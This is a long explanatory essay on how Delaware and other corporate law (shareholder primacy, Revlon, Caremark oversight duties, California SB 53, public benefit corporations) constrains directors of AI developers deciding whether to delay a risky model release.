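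The complaint drew on press reports about Meta's internal documents. According to one document, increased use of Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. According to another, a change to Facebook's algorithm had made Facebook "an angrier place." Meta had defended its record by citing the $5 billion it spent on safety, but McRitchie compared this with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

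He also argued that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, so he gained when Meta beat the market, even if the rest of the market lost value as a result. If that counted as a conflict, the directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. In practice, a court would have had to judge whether Meta's business model harmed the economy.

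Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He wrote that the formula refers to the corporation and *its* stockholders, which means people in their role as investors in that one company. No Delaware court had said so expressly, but he found the assumption throughout the case law. When one company buys another, for example, judges ask whether the seller's stockholders got a good price. An investor with equal stakes in both companies would not care about the price, because any loss on one stake would be a gain on the other. McRitchie's theory would also have made a director's large shareholding a reason for suspicion, whereas Delaware judges treat it as a reason to trust her because it aligns her interests with those of other stockholders.

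The opinion also gives a historical reason. Since the early nineteenth century, American courts have based directors' duties on the money that investors entrust to a particular company. Directors must look after that capital and try to make it grow, but investors do not entrust them with the rest of their portfolios.

Laster thought McRitchie's best argument was the practical one, that a duty tied to a single company encourages that company to push costs onto others. He called this a serious concern but doubted the remedy. Citing the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he noted that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. An investor who owns every company in an industry would gain if they all produced less and charged more. In AI, a fund that owned shares in two rival developers might want both to slow down, which could make the public safer, but it might also want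 them to stop competing on price.

Laster also pointed out that Delaware has only about a million people and cannot force anyone to use its law. If it made companies answer for all their externalities, those that objected would incorporate in another state. Governments can regulate harmful conduct directly, and Delaware supports them by treating a director who knowingly breaks the law for profit as disloyal. Laster wrote that to ask more of state company law is "to pick the wrong tool for the job."

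Founders who agree with McRitchie can still write the duty he wanted into a charter. Laster drafted sample clauses, including one that would limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. He thought a court could declare actions outside that purpose void. The public benefit corporation is a ready-made version of the same idea, because its directors must balance profit against other interests.

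CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts the result but argues that Laster overstated how far boards focus on one company. Boards already defer to diversified investors in many ways. For instance, they avoid buying unrelated businesses because investors can spread their own risk, even though staying specialized makes each company more likely to fail. If boards may accommodate investors in this way, they may also choose to avoid externalities, provided stockholders accept this. At Meta, that would be Zuckerberg's decision, because he held a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity.

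If McRitchie had won, directors' duties would have come closer to a duty to contain risky technology, but would not have become one. A duty to diversified investors would count harm to people only as far as it reduced the value of shares, so a disaster that killed many poor people might count for almost nothing.

### When someone offers to buy the company

A takeover bid removes much of a board's freedom, because directors who agree to sell the company for cash can no longer justify their decisions by its long-term future. The leading case is *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1986), whose facts are set out in Laster's opinion. Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the financier Ron Perelman, offered $47.50 a share for the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's board resisted, partly by giving stockholders notes (a form of debt) in exchange for some of their shares. The board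 later chose a friendlier buyer, the private equity firm Forstmann Little, at $57.25 a share. Pantry Pride had bid $56.25 and promised to top any Forstmann offer, but the board gave Forstmann special rights that would effectively end the auction. In return, Forstmann agreed to support the value of the notes, which had fallen.

The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by protecting the noteholders. Once they had decided to sell the company, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders." A board may normally help other groups if stockholders also benefit in some way, but stockholders who are bought out for cash don't share in any later benefit.

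Directors can avoid this duty by refusing to sell. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep its poison pill against an offer of $70 a share because the directors honestly believed, after a proper investigation, that the company was worth more. Another buyer paid $143 a share five years later. A board that uses a pill must meet a stricter test than the business judgment rule. It has to justify the pill by the company's value, since the craigslist case showed that a social mission is not enough.

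Suppose a bidder offers $1 trillion in cash for the $900 billion AI company and promises to release the model immediately. The directors may refuse if they honestly conclude that the company will be worth more than that in the long run, but not solely because the bidder would end the delay. If they decide to sell, and a second bidder offers $990 billion and would keep the delay, they must favor the higher offer, whatever the danger to the public, unless that offer is less likely to go through.

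Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is an example of a board selling a company with a public role. Musk offered $54.20 a share in cash that April, or about $44 billion, and made clear that he wanted looser rules on what people could post. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill the next day but agreed to the sale within two weeks. Technology shares then fell, and in July Musk tried to withdraw. The board sued in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, and he did so in October at the original price. He soon dismissed about half of the staff, including many who worked on content moderation.

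In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an expert cites Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. If Twitter's directors had feared that Musk would harm public debate, ordinary Delaware law would not have let them accept a lower cash price from a buyer they trusted more. By the summer of 2022, his offer was well above the market price, so their duty to stockholders gave them strong reason to hold him to the deal. The directors may not have wanted to put the public first, and people still disagree about whether Musk's changes did harm.

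### Is shareholder primacy law or custom?

Lawyers have disagreed about whom directors serve since at least 1931, when Adolf Berle argued that directors held their powers for stockholders alone. E. Merrick Dodd replied that public opinion was coming to see companies as also having a social role. Berle conceded in 1954 that Dodd had won, but Laster notes that Berle was describing managers' attitudes, not a change in the law.

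Law professor Lynn Stout, the best-known modern critic of shareholder primacy, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that no Delaware statute requires directors to maximize profit and that most charters allow a company to pursue any lawful purpose. She regarded *Dodge* as an old dispute between a controlling stockholder and a minority, and *Revlon* as a narrow rule for companies about to be sold. In all other cases, she argued, the business judgment rule lets directors sacrifice profit without penalty. She saw shareholder primacy as a custom that managers adopted because of how they were paid and what business schools taught.

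Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thought this confused what directors can get away with and what they owe. In a 2015 article that Laster quotes, he wrote that they must "make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may help other groups only as a means to it. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge defends a similar position in *The Profit Motive* (2023). He argues that judges' deference to boards does not change the goal directors are supposed to pursue. Strine did not want companies to neglect workers or the environment, but he feared that pretending companies were free to put such interests first would distract reformers from the regulation that could protect them. Since leaving the bench, he has shown more sympathy for changing company law itself, and he supports wider use of public benefit corporations.

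The two sides agree that the board citing lawsuits and reputation is safe, but disagree about the board that cites only the good of humanity. Strine and Bainbridge have the stronger case on the second board in Delaware. The craigslist ruling rejected a policy much like that board's, and *McRitchie* describes maximizing the company's long-term value for its stockholders as an obligation. Stout's account better describes what usually happens to directors, since almost none are penalized for generosity. But the rule can still discourage restraint, because conscientious directors try to do their duty even when no one will enforce it.

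### Britain and the other American states

Some legislatures have told boards to look beyond shareholders. Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way she honestly considers most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so she must "have regard" to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. A British board would therefore have to consider people its model might hurt, but its goal would still be to benefit shareholders, unless the company's constitution sets another purpose.

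Enforcement of directors' duties is weak. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused, largely on the ground that directors rather than courts should decide how to weigh competing considerations.

More than thirty US states, though not Delaware, have "constituency statutes" that let directors consider employees, customers and communities. Many date from the 1980s, when legislatures wanted to help local companies resist takeovers. Pennsylvania's goes further than most, because its directors need not treat any one group's interests as dominant. Under a law like that, the board that cited only humanity's safety would have a stronger legal defense, and directors selling the company could more easily justify choosing the safer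 buyer. Critics object that managers can use this freedom to protect their own jobs, since a board that may serve any group can find an excuse for almost any decision.

These statutes generally say that directors "may" consider other groups, but do not give those groups standing to sue. A board that releases the model on Monday can rely on the same law as a board that waits. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) argues that the legal forms of AI companies, including ordinary corporations such as Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI, give directors discretion without determining how they use it. Ordinary company law permits almost any short delay that directors can honestly link to the company's interests, but it does not require them to delay. The closest it comes to such a requirement is the oversight duty, under which directors must set up and heed a system for reporting serious legal and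 safety risks.

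## When ignoring safety risks breaches a director's duty

Directors of a Delaware company can breach their oversight duty, also called the Caremark duty, if they make no good-faith effort to learn about serious risks or to respond to what they learn.

### The two-part test

Under the test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a stockholder can prove a breach in two ways. The first is to show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to them. An AI company's board could be liable on this ground if it never arranged to hear from its safety staff. The second is to show that the directors set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring "red flags," or warning signs. This could apply to a board that received a report that the company's new model could help people make pathogens and did nothing in response.

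Both parts require bad faith. Directors who set up a mediocre reporting system, or who discuss a warning and misjudge it, have at worst been careless. Directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, although a judge can infer this from how little they did.

This requirement makes oversight suits hard to win, but expensive for directors who lose. *Stone* treated bad faith as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the standard charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness doesn't apply. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, stresses this in a guide to AI risk for boards. Delaware law also bars the company from reimbursing directors who acted in bad faith, so they depend on their insurance.

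### What the boards in the leading cases lacked

Until the 1990s, Delaware law largely allowed directors to wait until problems came to their attention. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's supreme court held that they had no duty to set up a system for detecting wrongdoing unless they had some reason to suspect it.

Caremark International, a health care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it. After a four-year federal investigation, it pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the two sides agreed to a settlement that required no payment from the directors. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved the settlement because he thought the claims were weak. The company had an ethics guide and an internal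 audit plan, so its board had made some effort. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists, and later judges based the modern duty on that passage.

In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees did not report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Court of Chancery called the suit a "classic Caremark claim" and dismissed it, and the supreme court agreed. Although AmSouth's compliance system had failed, the directors did have one, with a compliance department and regular reports to the board from the officer in charge.

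Stockholders rarely overcame this obstacle until the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. Its managers had known of positive listeria tests for some time, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. According to the law firm Skadden (2019), the judges were particularly troubled that managers had not shown the directors reports containing "red, or at least yellow, flags."

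Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report contamination. The directors argued that the company followed federal food rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this did not show any effort by the board itself to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It let the suit proceed, and the case later settled for $60 million.

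Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and received no regular reports on it or employee safety complaints through any established channel. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors treated the disaster largely as a public relations problem, and the plane kept flying until the second crash in March 2019. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn therefore let the stockholders proceed under both parts of the test.

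Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. According to JD Supra, the stockholders alleged that the board had "a misplaced focus on rapid production." Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, so its position resembled that of an AI company whose rival is about to release a similar model.

The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen is a clearer example of ignored warnings. A subsidiary collected leftover cancer drugs from vials and repackaged them in syringes, in breach of federal drug law. Stockholders sued the directors, citing as warnings a law firm's report on gaps in compliance, a former executive's lawsuit and a federal subpoena. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Explains How AmerisourceBergen Plaintiffs Caremark Claim Passed Pre-Suit Demand Test* (2020) reports that Vice Chancellor Glasscock let the suit go ahead.

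Officers owe a similar duty. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster held that the company's former head of human resources had to watch for problems within his own area and report them upward. At an AI company, the same rule would cover a chief executive or head of safety who withheld alarming test results from the board.

These cases suggest that a stockholder's lawyer would check an AI company's minutes for evidence that the board heard about safety. *Marchand* would apply most naturally to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, for which AI models are the main product, as ice cream was for Blue Bell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers and found board-level risk oversight at only three. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90% on this measure. Anthropic scored 25%,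 because its board approves the safety policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards but has no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less. A board may hear about safety even if the company's published policy does not mention it, but the minutes would have to show that it did.

A company may also use AI to watch for risks. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) advise that directors need not understand the algorithm but should know what it monitors and act on evidence that it is missing things. Matera (2026) expects such systems to make good faith harder to show, because nobody can fully explain how they work. The systems also leave detailed records, which could help either side in a lawsuit.

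### Legal risk and business risk

Blue Bell, Boeing and AmerisourceBergen all operated under detailed safety laws. Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for missing a danger that no law required the company to avoid.

The leading decision concerns Citigroup, which lost billions on securities backed by risky mortgages. Its stockholders argued that the directors had ignored obvious red flags, including falling house prices and the collapse of other lenders. In 2009 Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that the warnings pointed to a worsening market, not to wrongdoing inside the bank. To hold the directors liable for misjudging a business risk, he would have had to second-guess their decision, which the business judgment rule forbids.

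This distinction also applies to newer technologies, as cybersecurity cases show. After hackers stole the data of hundreds of millions of Marriott guests, a stockholder sued the directors in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021). Bafus and colleagues note that the court wrote that "corporate governance must evolve" to address such risks. It still dismissed the suit, partly because the stockholder had not shown that the directors knowingly let Marriott break the law. A year later the court dismissed a similar suit over a hack of the software company SolarWinds.

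If no law restricted the release of a dangerous AI model, the developer's directors could argue that they had faced a business risk, as Citigroup's directors had. Their argument would be weaker than Citigroup's because the model endangers lives and could expose the developer to lawsuits. But it might well succeed, so the oversight duty depends heavily on what legislatures have required of AI companies.

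### How a safety policy becomes a legal obligation

California became the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest requirements, including publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escaping control.

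Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Blue Bell's board had no such arrangement. A director who receives these reports will struggle to claim that nobody told her about a problem.

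New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same $500 million threshold for large developers. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have come much closer to a duty of containment, but Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed it.

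Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors found that a company was ignoring its own safety policy, their finding would be a clear red flag for the board.

For directors, the most important part of SB 53 is the requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that violates its own framework therefore violates California law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, a company could generally break its own safety policy without breaking the law.

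Suppose the company in the worked example has promised in its framework not to release a model until its safety staff have finished testing for biological risks. The staff report that they need three more months. The directors read the report, understand that an early release would violate the framework, and vote to release the model on Monday anyway. If they considered only the money, they would weigh a $2 billion gain against a $1 million penalty, which is 0.05% of the gain.

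Delaware law does not let directors knowingly break the law for profit, because it treats doing so as disloyal. In a 2011 case, stockholders alleged that Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded the previous year and killed 29 miners, treated safety violations as a cost of doing business. Leo Strine, then a Court of Chancery judge, wrote in that case that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The same rule would apply if the AI company's legal obligation came from California, because directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly violate any state's valid law.

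The AI company's directors would thus face personal liability for a decision that the business judgment rule would otherwise protect. Applying settled law on deliberate lawbreaking to SB 53 would extend that law only slightly, although no Delaware court has yet done so.

The company writes the framework, so it decides how strict the obligation is. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The directors could therefore remove the promise about testing on Friday and release the model on Monday without violating the framework. They would have to justify the change publicly, and they could not make false or misleading statements about the risk. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows that a company can loosen its commitments openly. A company can also weaken the obligation by writing vague commitments from the start,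 because directors can't knowingly violate a commitment if nobody can tell what it means.

Even a clear violation might leave a stockholder with little to recover. If nothing went wrong after the release, the company would have gained $2 billion and lost at most a fine and some legal costs. A stockholder could instead ask a judge to block the release, but she would have to learn of the plan in time and want to stop it.

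### Whether the duty reaches AI harms

According to Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), Delaware's courts have not yet decided how the oversight duty applies to AI. He thinks *Marchand* could make claims easier against companies for which AI is central or high-risk. His main contribution is to connect directors' duties with injured people's lawsuits against companies. Once a jury has found that a product causes a certain kind of harm, directors can no longer plausibly treat that harm as unforeseeable.

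In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenage user. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Petrin quotes John Coates, a corporate law professor at Harvard, who asked afterward, "What do the Meta and Alphabet boards of directors do with this fact?" Petrin thinks the boards would find it difficult to defend doing nothing.

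In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that a verdict of this kind makes product safety mission-critical, which triggers directors' duty to monitor it under *Marchand*. A $4.2 million award is trivial for Meta, so the argument is more convincing if Meta faces many similar claims.

The parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Gadinis also sees the pattern of *Marchand* in their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch a model before a competitor. These allegations closely resemble the worked example. But the parents are suing over their son's death and lack standing to enforce the directors' duties. Their case could still produce documents or a verdict that a stockholder might later use.

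The recent suit that came closest to testing directors' oversight at a large technology company concerned privacy. Meta's stockholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had knowingly let the company violate a 2012 federal order on user data, which led to a $5 billion fine. The trial opened in July 2025, but the two sides settled on its second day, and the defendants later agreed to pay $190 million. Because of the settlement, the court did not rule on whether the directors had breached their duty. A suit over the violation of a safety framework would rely on much the same theory.

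Petrin's argument works best for harms that have happened before. Directors would have no earlier verdict about an engineered pathogen to learn from, and Petrin acknowledges that they are harder to blame for harms that are difficult to anticipate. But directors of AI developers may not be able to rely on this excuse, because their companies test whether models can help people make biological weapons, publish frameworks about the danger and, in Anthropic's case, warn investors in a prospectus about catastrophe. Directors who approve such documents can hardly claim that they never considered the risk.

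Other scholars want the duty to cover more. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that any company running largely on AI agents may be in Blue Bell's position if no system reports the agents' risks to the board, and a post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that EU law has created a separate duty of "AI due care." Petrin, by contrast, expects directors' own liability to become less important over the long term. He thinks that as AI takes over more decisions, the law may hold companies responsible for harm whether or not any manager was personally at fault.

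### What the duty cannot do

Oversight suits usually follow a disaster. Stockholders normally need to show that the company lost money, and in these cases the losses came after people had died or regulators had imposed large penalties. Stockholders also need evidence of what the board knew. They can demand to see minutes and board papers before suing, and the suit against Blue Bell's directors relied on such records. But a demand takes weeks or months, and stockholders must usually have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. The threat of a later suit may still make directors more careful, and is probably why law firms send them so many guides to AI oversight.

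Because oversight suits are derivative, the $237.5 million in the Boeing case went to Boeing, and the families of the 346 dead had to bring their own claims. If an AI disaster bankrupted a company, the remedy would be nearly useless, because whatever the directors or their insurers paid would go to the company, and the victims would have to share it with the other creditors.

Above all, the duty requires directors to pay attention to safety risks "without specifying conclusions," as Gadinis puts it. Suppose the AI company's framework contains no promise about testing, and no other law forbids the release. The directors spend an afternoon questioning the safety staff, commission an outside review, record their reasons and release the model on Monday. They have almost certainly satisfied the oversight duty, even if the safety staff were right.

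## The public benefit corporation and its duty to balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) changes whose interests directors serve, whereas the oversight duty only makes them pay attention to danger. Delaware created the form in 2013 for founders who wanted a for-profit company with a social purpose, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use it.

### What the statute asks of directors

The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of Delaware's company statute (sections 361 to 368) adds a few rules to ordinary company law, which otherwise still applies. Directors must balance the "pecuniary interests" of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't rank these interests or set out how to trade one against another.

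Founders write the company's public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people other than stockholders, or a reduction in a bad one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. The word "responsible" supports a three-month safety delay. A permanent shutdown is harder to justify under this wording, because a company that has shut down its models is no longer developing or maintaining them. Founders who want directors to consider a shutdown could say so in the charter.

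A company can also reword its purpose. The software developer Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in its 2021 document, and that later versions referred instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." An informed and disinterested decision therefore fails only if no sensible person would approve it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, but it protects decisions that serve the public as well as those that serve stockholders.

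Directors who fail this test still face little financial risk. Unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, the statute does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty, so the standard charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness also covers such a failure. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict. In the worked example, a chief executive with $10 billion in shares would expect to gain about $12 million from the early release and could still count as disinterested.

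A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, reports the facts and assesses its own success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. An AI developer could release several generations of models between statements.

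### The three-month delay in a PBC

Suppose the company in the worked example is a PBC. Early release would leave its stockholders $1.1 billion better off on average. Everyone else would gain $3 billion from having the model sooner but bear $9.1 billion of the expected harm, which leaves them $6.1 billion worse off.

A board would wait to release the model if it gave a dollar lost by an outsider the same weight as a dollar earned by a stockholder, but would release it now if it valued the outsider's dollar at less than about 18 cents. The statute doesn't prevent directors from valuing that dollar at 15 cents, or require them to choose a number.

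If the directors choose to wait, they can openly record in the minutes that protecting other people is worth the money the delay will cost stockholders. At an ordinary company, a lawyer would want to add a business reason. PBC directors must still show that they considered the stockholders, because ignoring them would not be balancing. OpenAI's charter departs from the standard form by requiring directors to leave stockholders' money out of safety decisions.

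If the directors choose to release the model on Monday, they might cite in their minutes the low probability of disaster, the good the model would do and the risk that a careless rival will release first. A judge would very likely uphold this decision too. The directors could also argue that it serves the mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who helped design Anthropic's structure, reports that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who share that belief can count the $2 billion from early release as a gain for safety.

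A board that never read the safety report would fail the test, and so would a director with a secret stake in a rival, just as they would at an ordinary company. The rule against knowingly breaking the law also applies to a PBC.

The PBC form matters more for a permanent shutdown, which an ordinary board would struggle to defend. A PBC board could cite the danger to the public, if a sensible person might agree that the danger justified the loss. Stockholders who disagreed would probably lose in court, but they could elect new directors.

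### Who can enforce the balance

The people whom the directors must consider cannot sue them for failing to do so. Under Section 365, a person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct does not give the directors a duty to that person.

Stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out that ordinary derivative suits have no minimum, so William Shlensky could sue over the lack of lights at the Chicago Cubs' ballpark with two shares.

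This threshold falls sharply once the company is listed. While the $900 billion company is private, plaintiffs need shares worth $18 billion, so only founders and very large investors are likely to qualify, and they would profit most from an early release. After listing, plaintiffs need only $2 million in shares, so a thousand people with $2,000 each could sue together.

A diversified fund could easily meet the lower threshold and might have a reason to sue, because a disaster would damage its other investments. James McRitchie failed to persuade a court that Meta's directors had to consider such losses. At a PBC, the fund could argue that the directors never weighed the harm to outsiders. But if it won, it would probably get only an order blocking the release or telling the board to reconsider. Lawyers who bring these suits usually depend on a share of the money recovered, so few would want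 the case.

Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, according to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026). The obstacles to suing may help explain why there is so little case law, and they make the lack of rulings weak evidence that boards have been balancing well.

Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could intervene if OpenAI abandoned its commitment to humanity. The attorney general's authority is clearest over charities, such as the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors. The attorney general seems to have a much weaker basis for intervening in a PBC without a nonprofit parent, because Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the duty to balance unless the plaintiffs own enough shares.

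### Selling the company or leaving the form

A PBC board should have more room to turn down a high bid. In the earlier takeover example, *Revlon* obliged an ordinary board to favor the $1 trillion bid over a $990 billion bid from a buyer who would keep the delay. A PBC board could weigh the $10 billion difference against the danger to the public and choose the lower bid.

Gadinis told the Associated Press that the PBC charter is meant to keep directors out of the position Twitter's board was in when Elon Musk made his bid. Delaware's courts have not settled how *Revlon* applies to a PBC, or whether a PBC could defend a poison pill by citing its mission, as craigslist's directors tried to do.

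Stockholders would still have to approve the sale, and they could vote down the $990 billion offer. The higher bidder could also buy enough shares to elect its own board. The new directors could release the model and the company could remain a PBC, because the statute would protect their decision as well.

Leaving the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is easier than it once was. Under Delaware's 2013 law, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two-thirds to stop being one. Stockholders who objected to a conversion could make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. Legislators lowered the threshold for becoming a PBC to two-thirds in 2015, then abolished the special voting requirements and the buyout right in 2020.

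A company can now become a PBC, or stop being one, under the ordinary rule for changing a charter. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher requirement. The 2020 change made it easier for established companies to become PBCs. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public in 2013, became one in 2021. But founders who want the commitment to last now have to write a higher voting requirement into the charter themselves.

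### xAI, Inflection and Anthropic

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment." Nevada law formally requires more transparency than Delaware law. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company had to obtain an outside assessment every year and publish a report on its impact. Fan and Nguyen note that Musk was the only director, so he alone decided how to balance profit against the public interest.

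CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit status by May 2024, about fourteen months after its founding. Later that May, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. Investors may have wanted the change, but the timing doesn't show that they did. Few people noticed the change at the time, and Fan and Nguyen still described xAI as a benefit corporation in the spring of 2025. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the company merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July.

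Mustafa Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI as a PBC in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion the following year to build a personal chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the company's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. Inflection remained a PBC under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

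Microsoft got what it wanted from Inflection by hiring its staff rather than buying its shares. Britain's competition authority later treated the arrangement as a merger but let it stand. A PBC's extra freedom to refuse a takeover is of little use when a rival can hire the staff directly. The directors' duty to balance three sets of interests did not apply to Inflection's engineers, and California law generally prevents companies from stopping employees who want to join a competitor.

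Suleyman left Inflection only six months after his book with Bhaskar appeared. The episode shows that a duty on directors cannot keep a company's knowledge inside the company. It does not prove that the PBC form failed, since an ordinary startup could have lost its staff the same way.

Anthropic has become by far the most valuable PBC. It ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). The other listed PBCs that the Associated Press mentions, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

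In an interview that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI progress to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour. He described the company's approach as driving at 90 while working out how to go faster safely. The head of an ordinary company would be wise to justify the slower speed as good for business, but Amodei can defend it as part of the company's legal purpose.

Stockholders of a typical public benefit corporation (PBC) could vote out directors who developed technology too slowly for them. Anthropic's directors have more protection because its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust elects some of the board. Becoming a PBC does not create special voting shares, and other companies can create them too.

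### Legal cover and "greenwashing"

Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) value it mainly for the legal protection it gives directors. Directors who want to put safety first do not have to disguise their reasons, and their lawyers have less reason to advise against it. Weiss's argument that an ordinary corporation already offers much of this freedom is weakest for a shutdown or a sale at a low price to a safer buyer, because the PBC statute gives directors a defense that ordinary directors lack.

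The PBC form may also signal a company's intentions to customers and regulators, and help it recruit scarce researchers who care about safety. The Associated Press contrasts the form with Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil," which appeared in the company's 2004 prospectus but had no legal force. A PBC's purpose is written in its charter, and the company can change it only by a vote.

A signal is only useful, though, if careless companies would find it hard to send. PBC status requires only a few sentences in the charter and a report every two years, and xAI's short time as a benefit corporation suggests that leaving can be easy too. A company may also play down the signal when it needs investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its registration statement so that it can sound like a normal company.

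Critics object that nobody can enforce the balance. Greg Curtis runs Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company and well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely," because companies look virtuous while carrying on as usual. Curtis also worries that managers with several aims can always cite one of them to excuse a decision. For example, a board could defend releasing the dangerous model by pointing to the people it would help, or defend wasting money by calling the waste a public benefit.

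Public benefit is also hard to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and never ask the right questions about it. Directors who hold that belief could still pass the statute's test, which requires them to be informed and disinterested but not to hear from anyone who disagrees.

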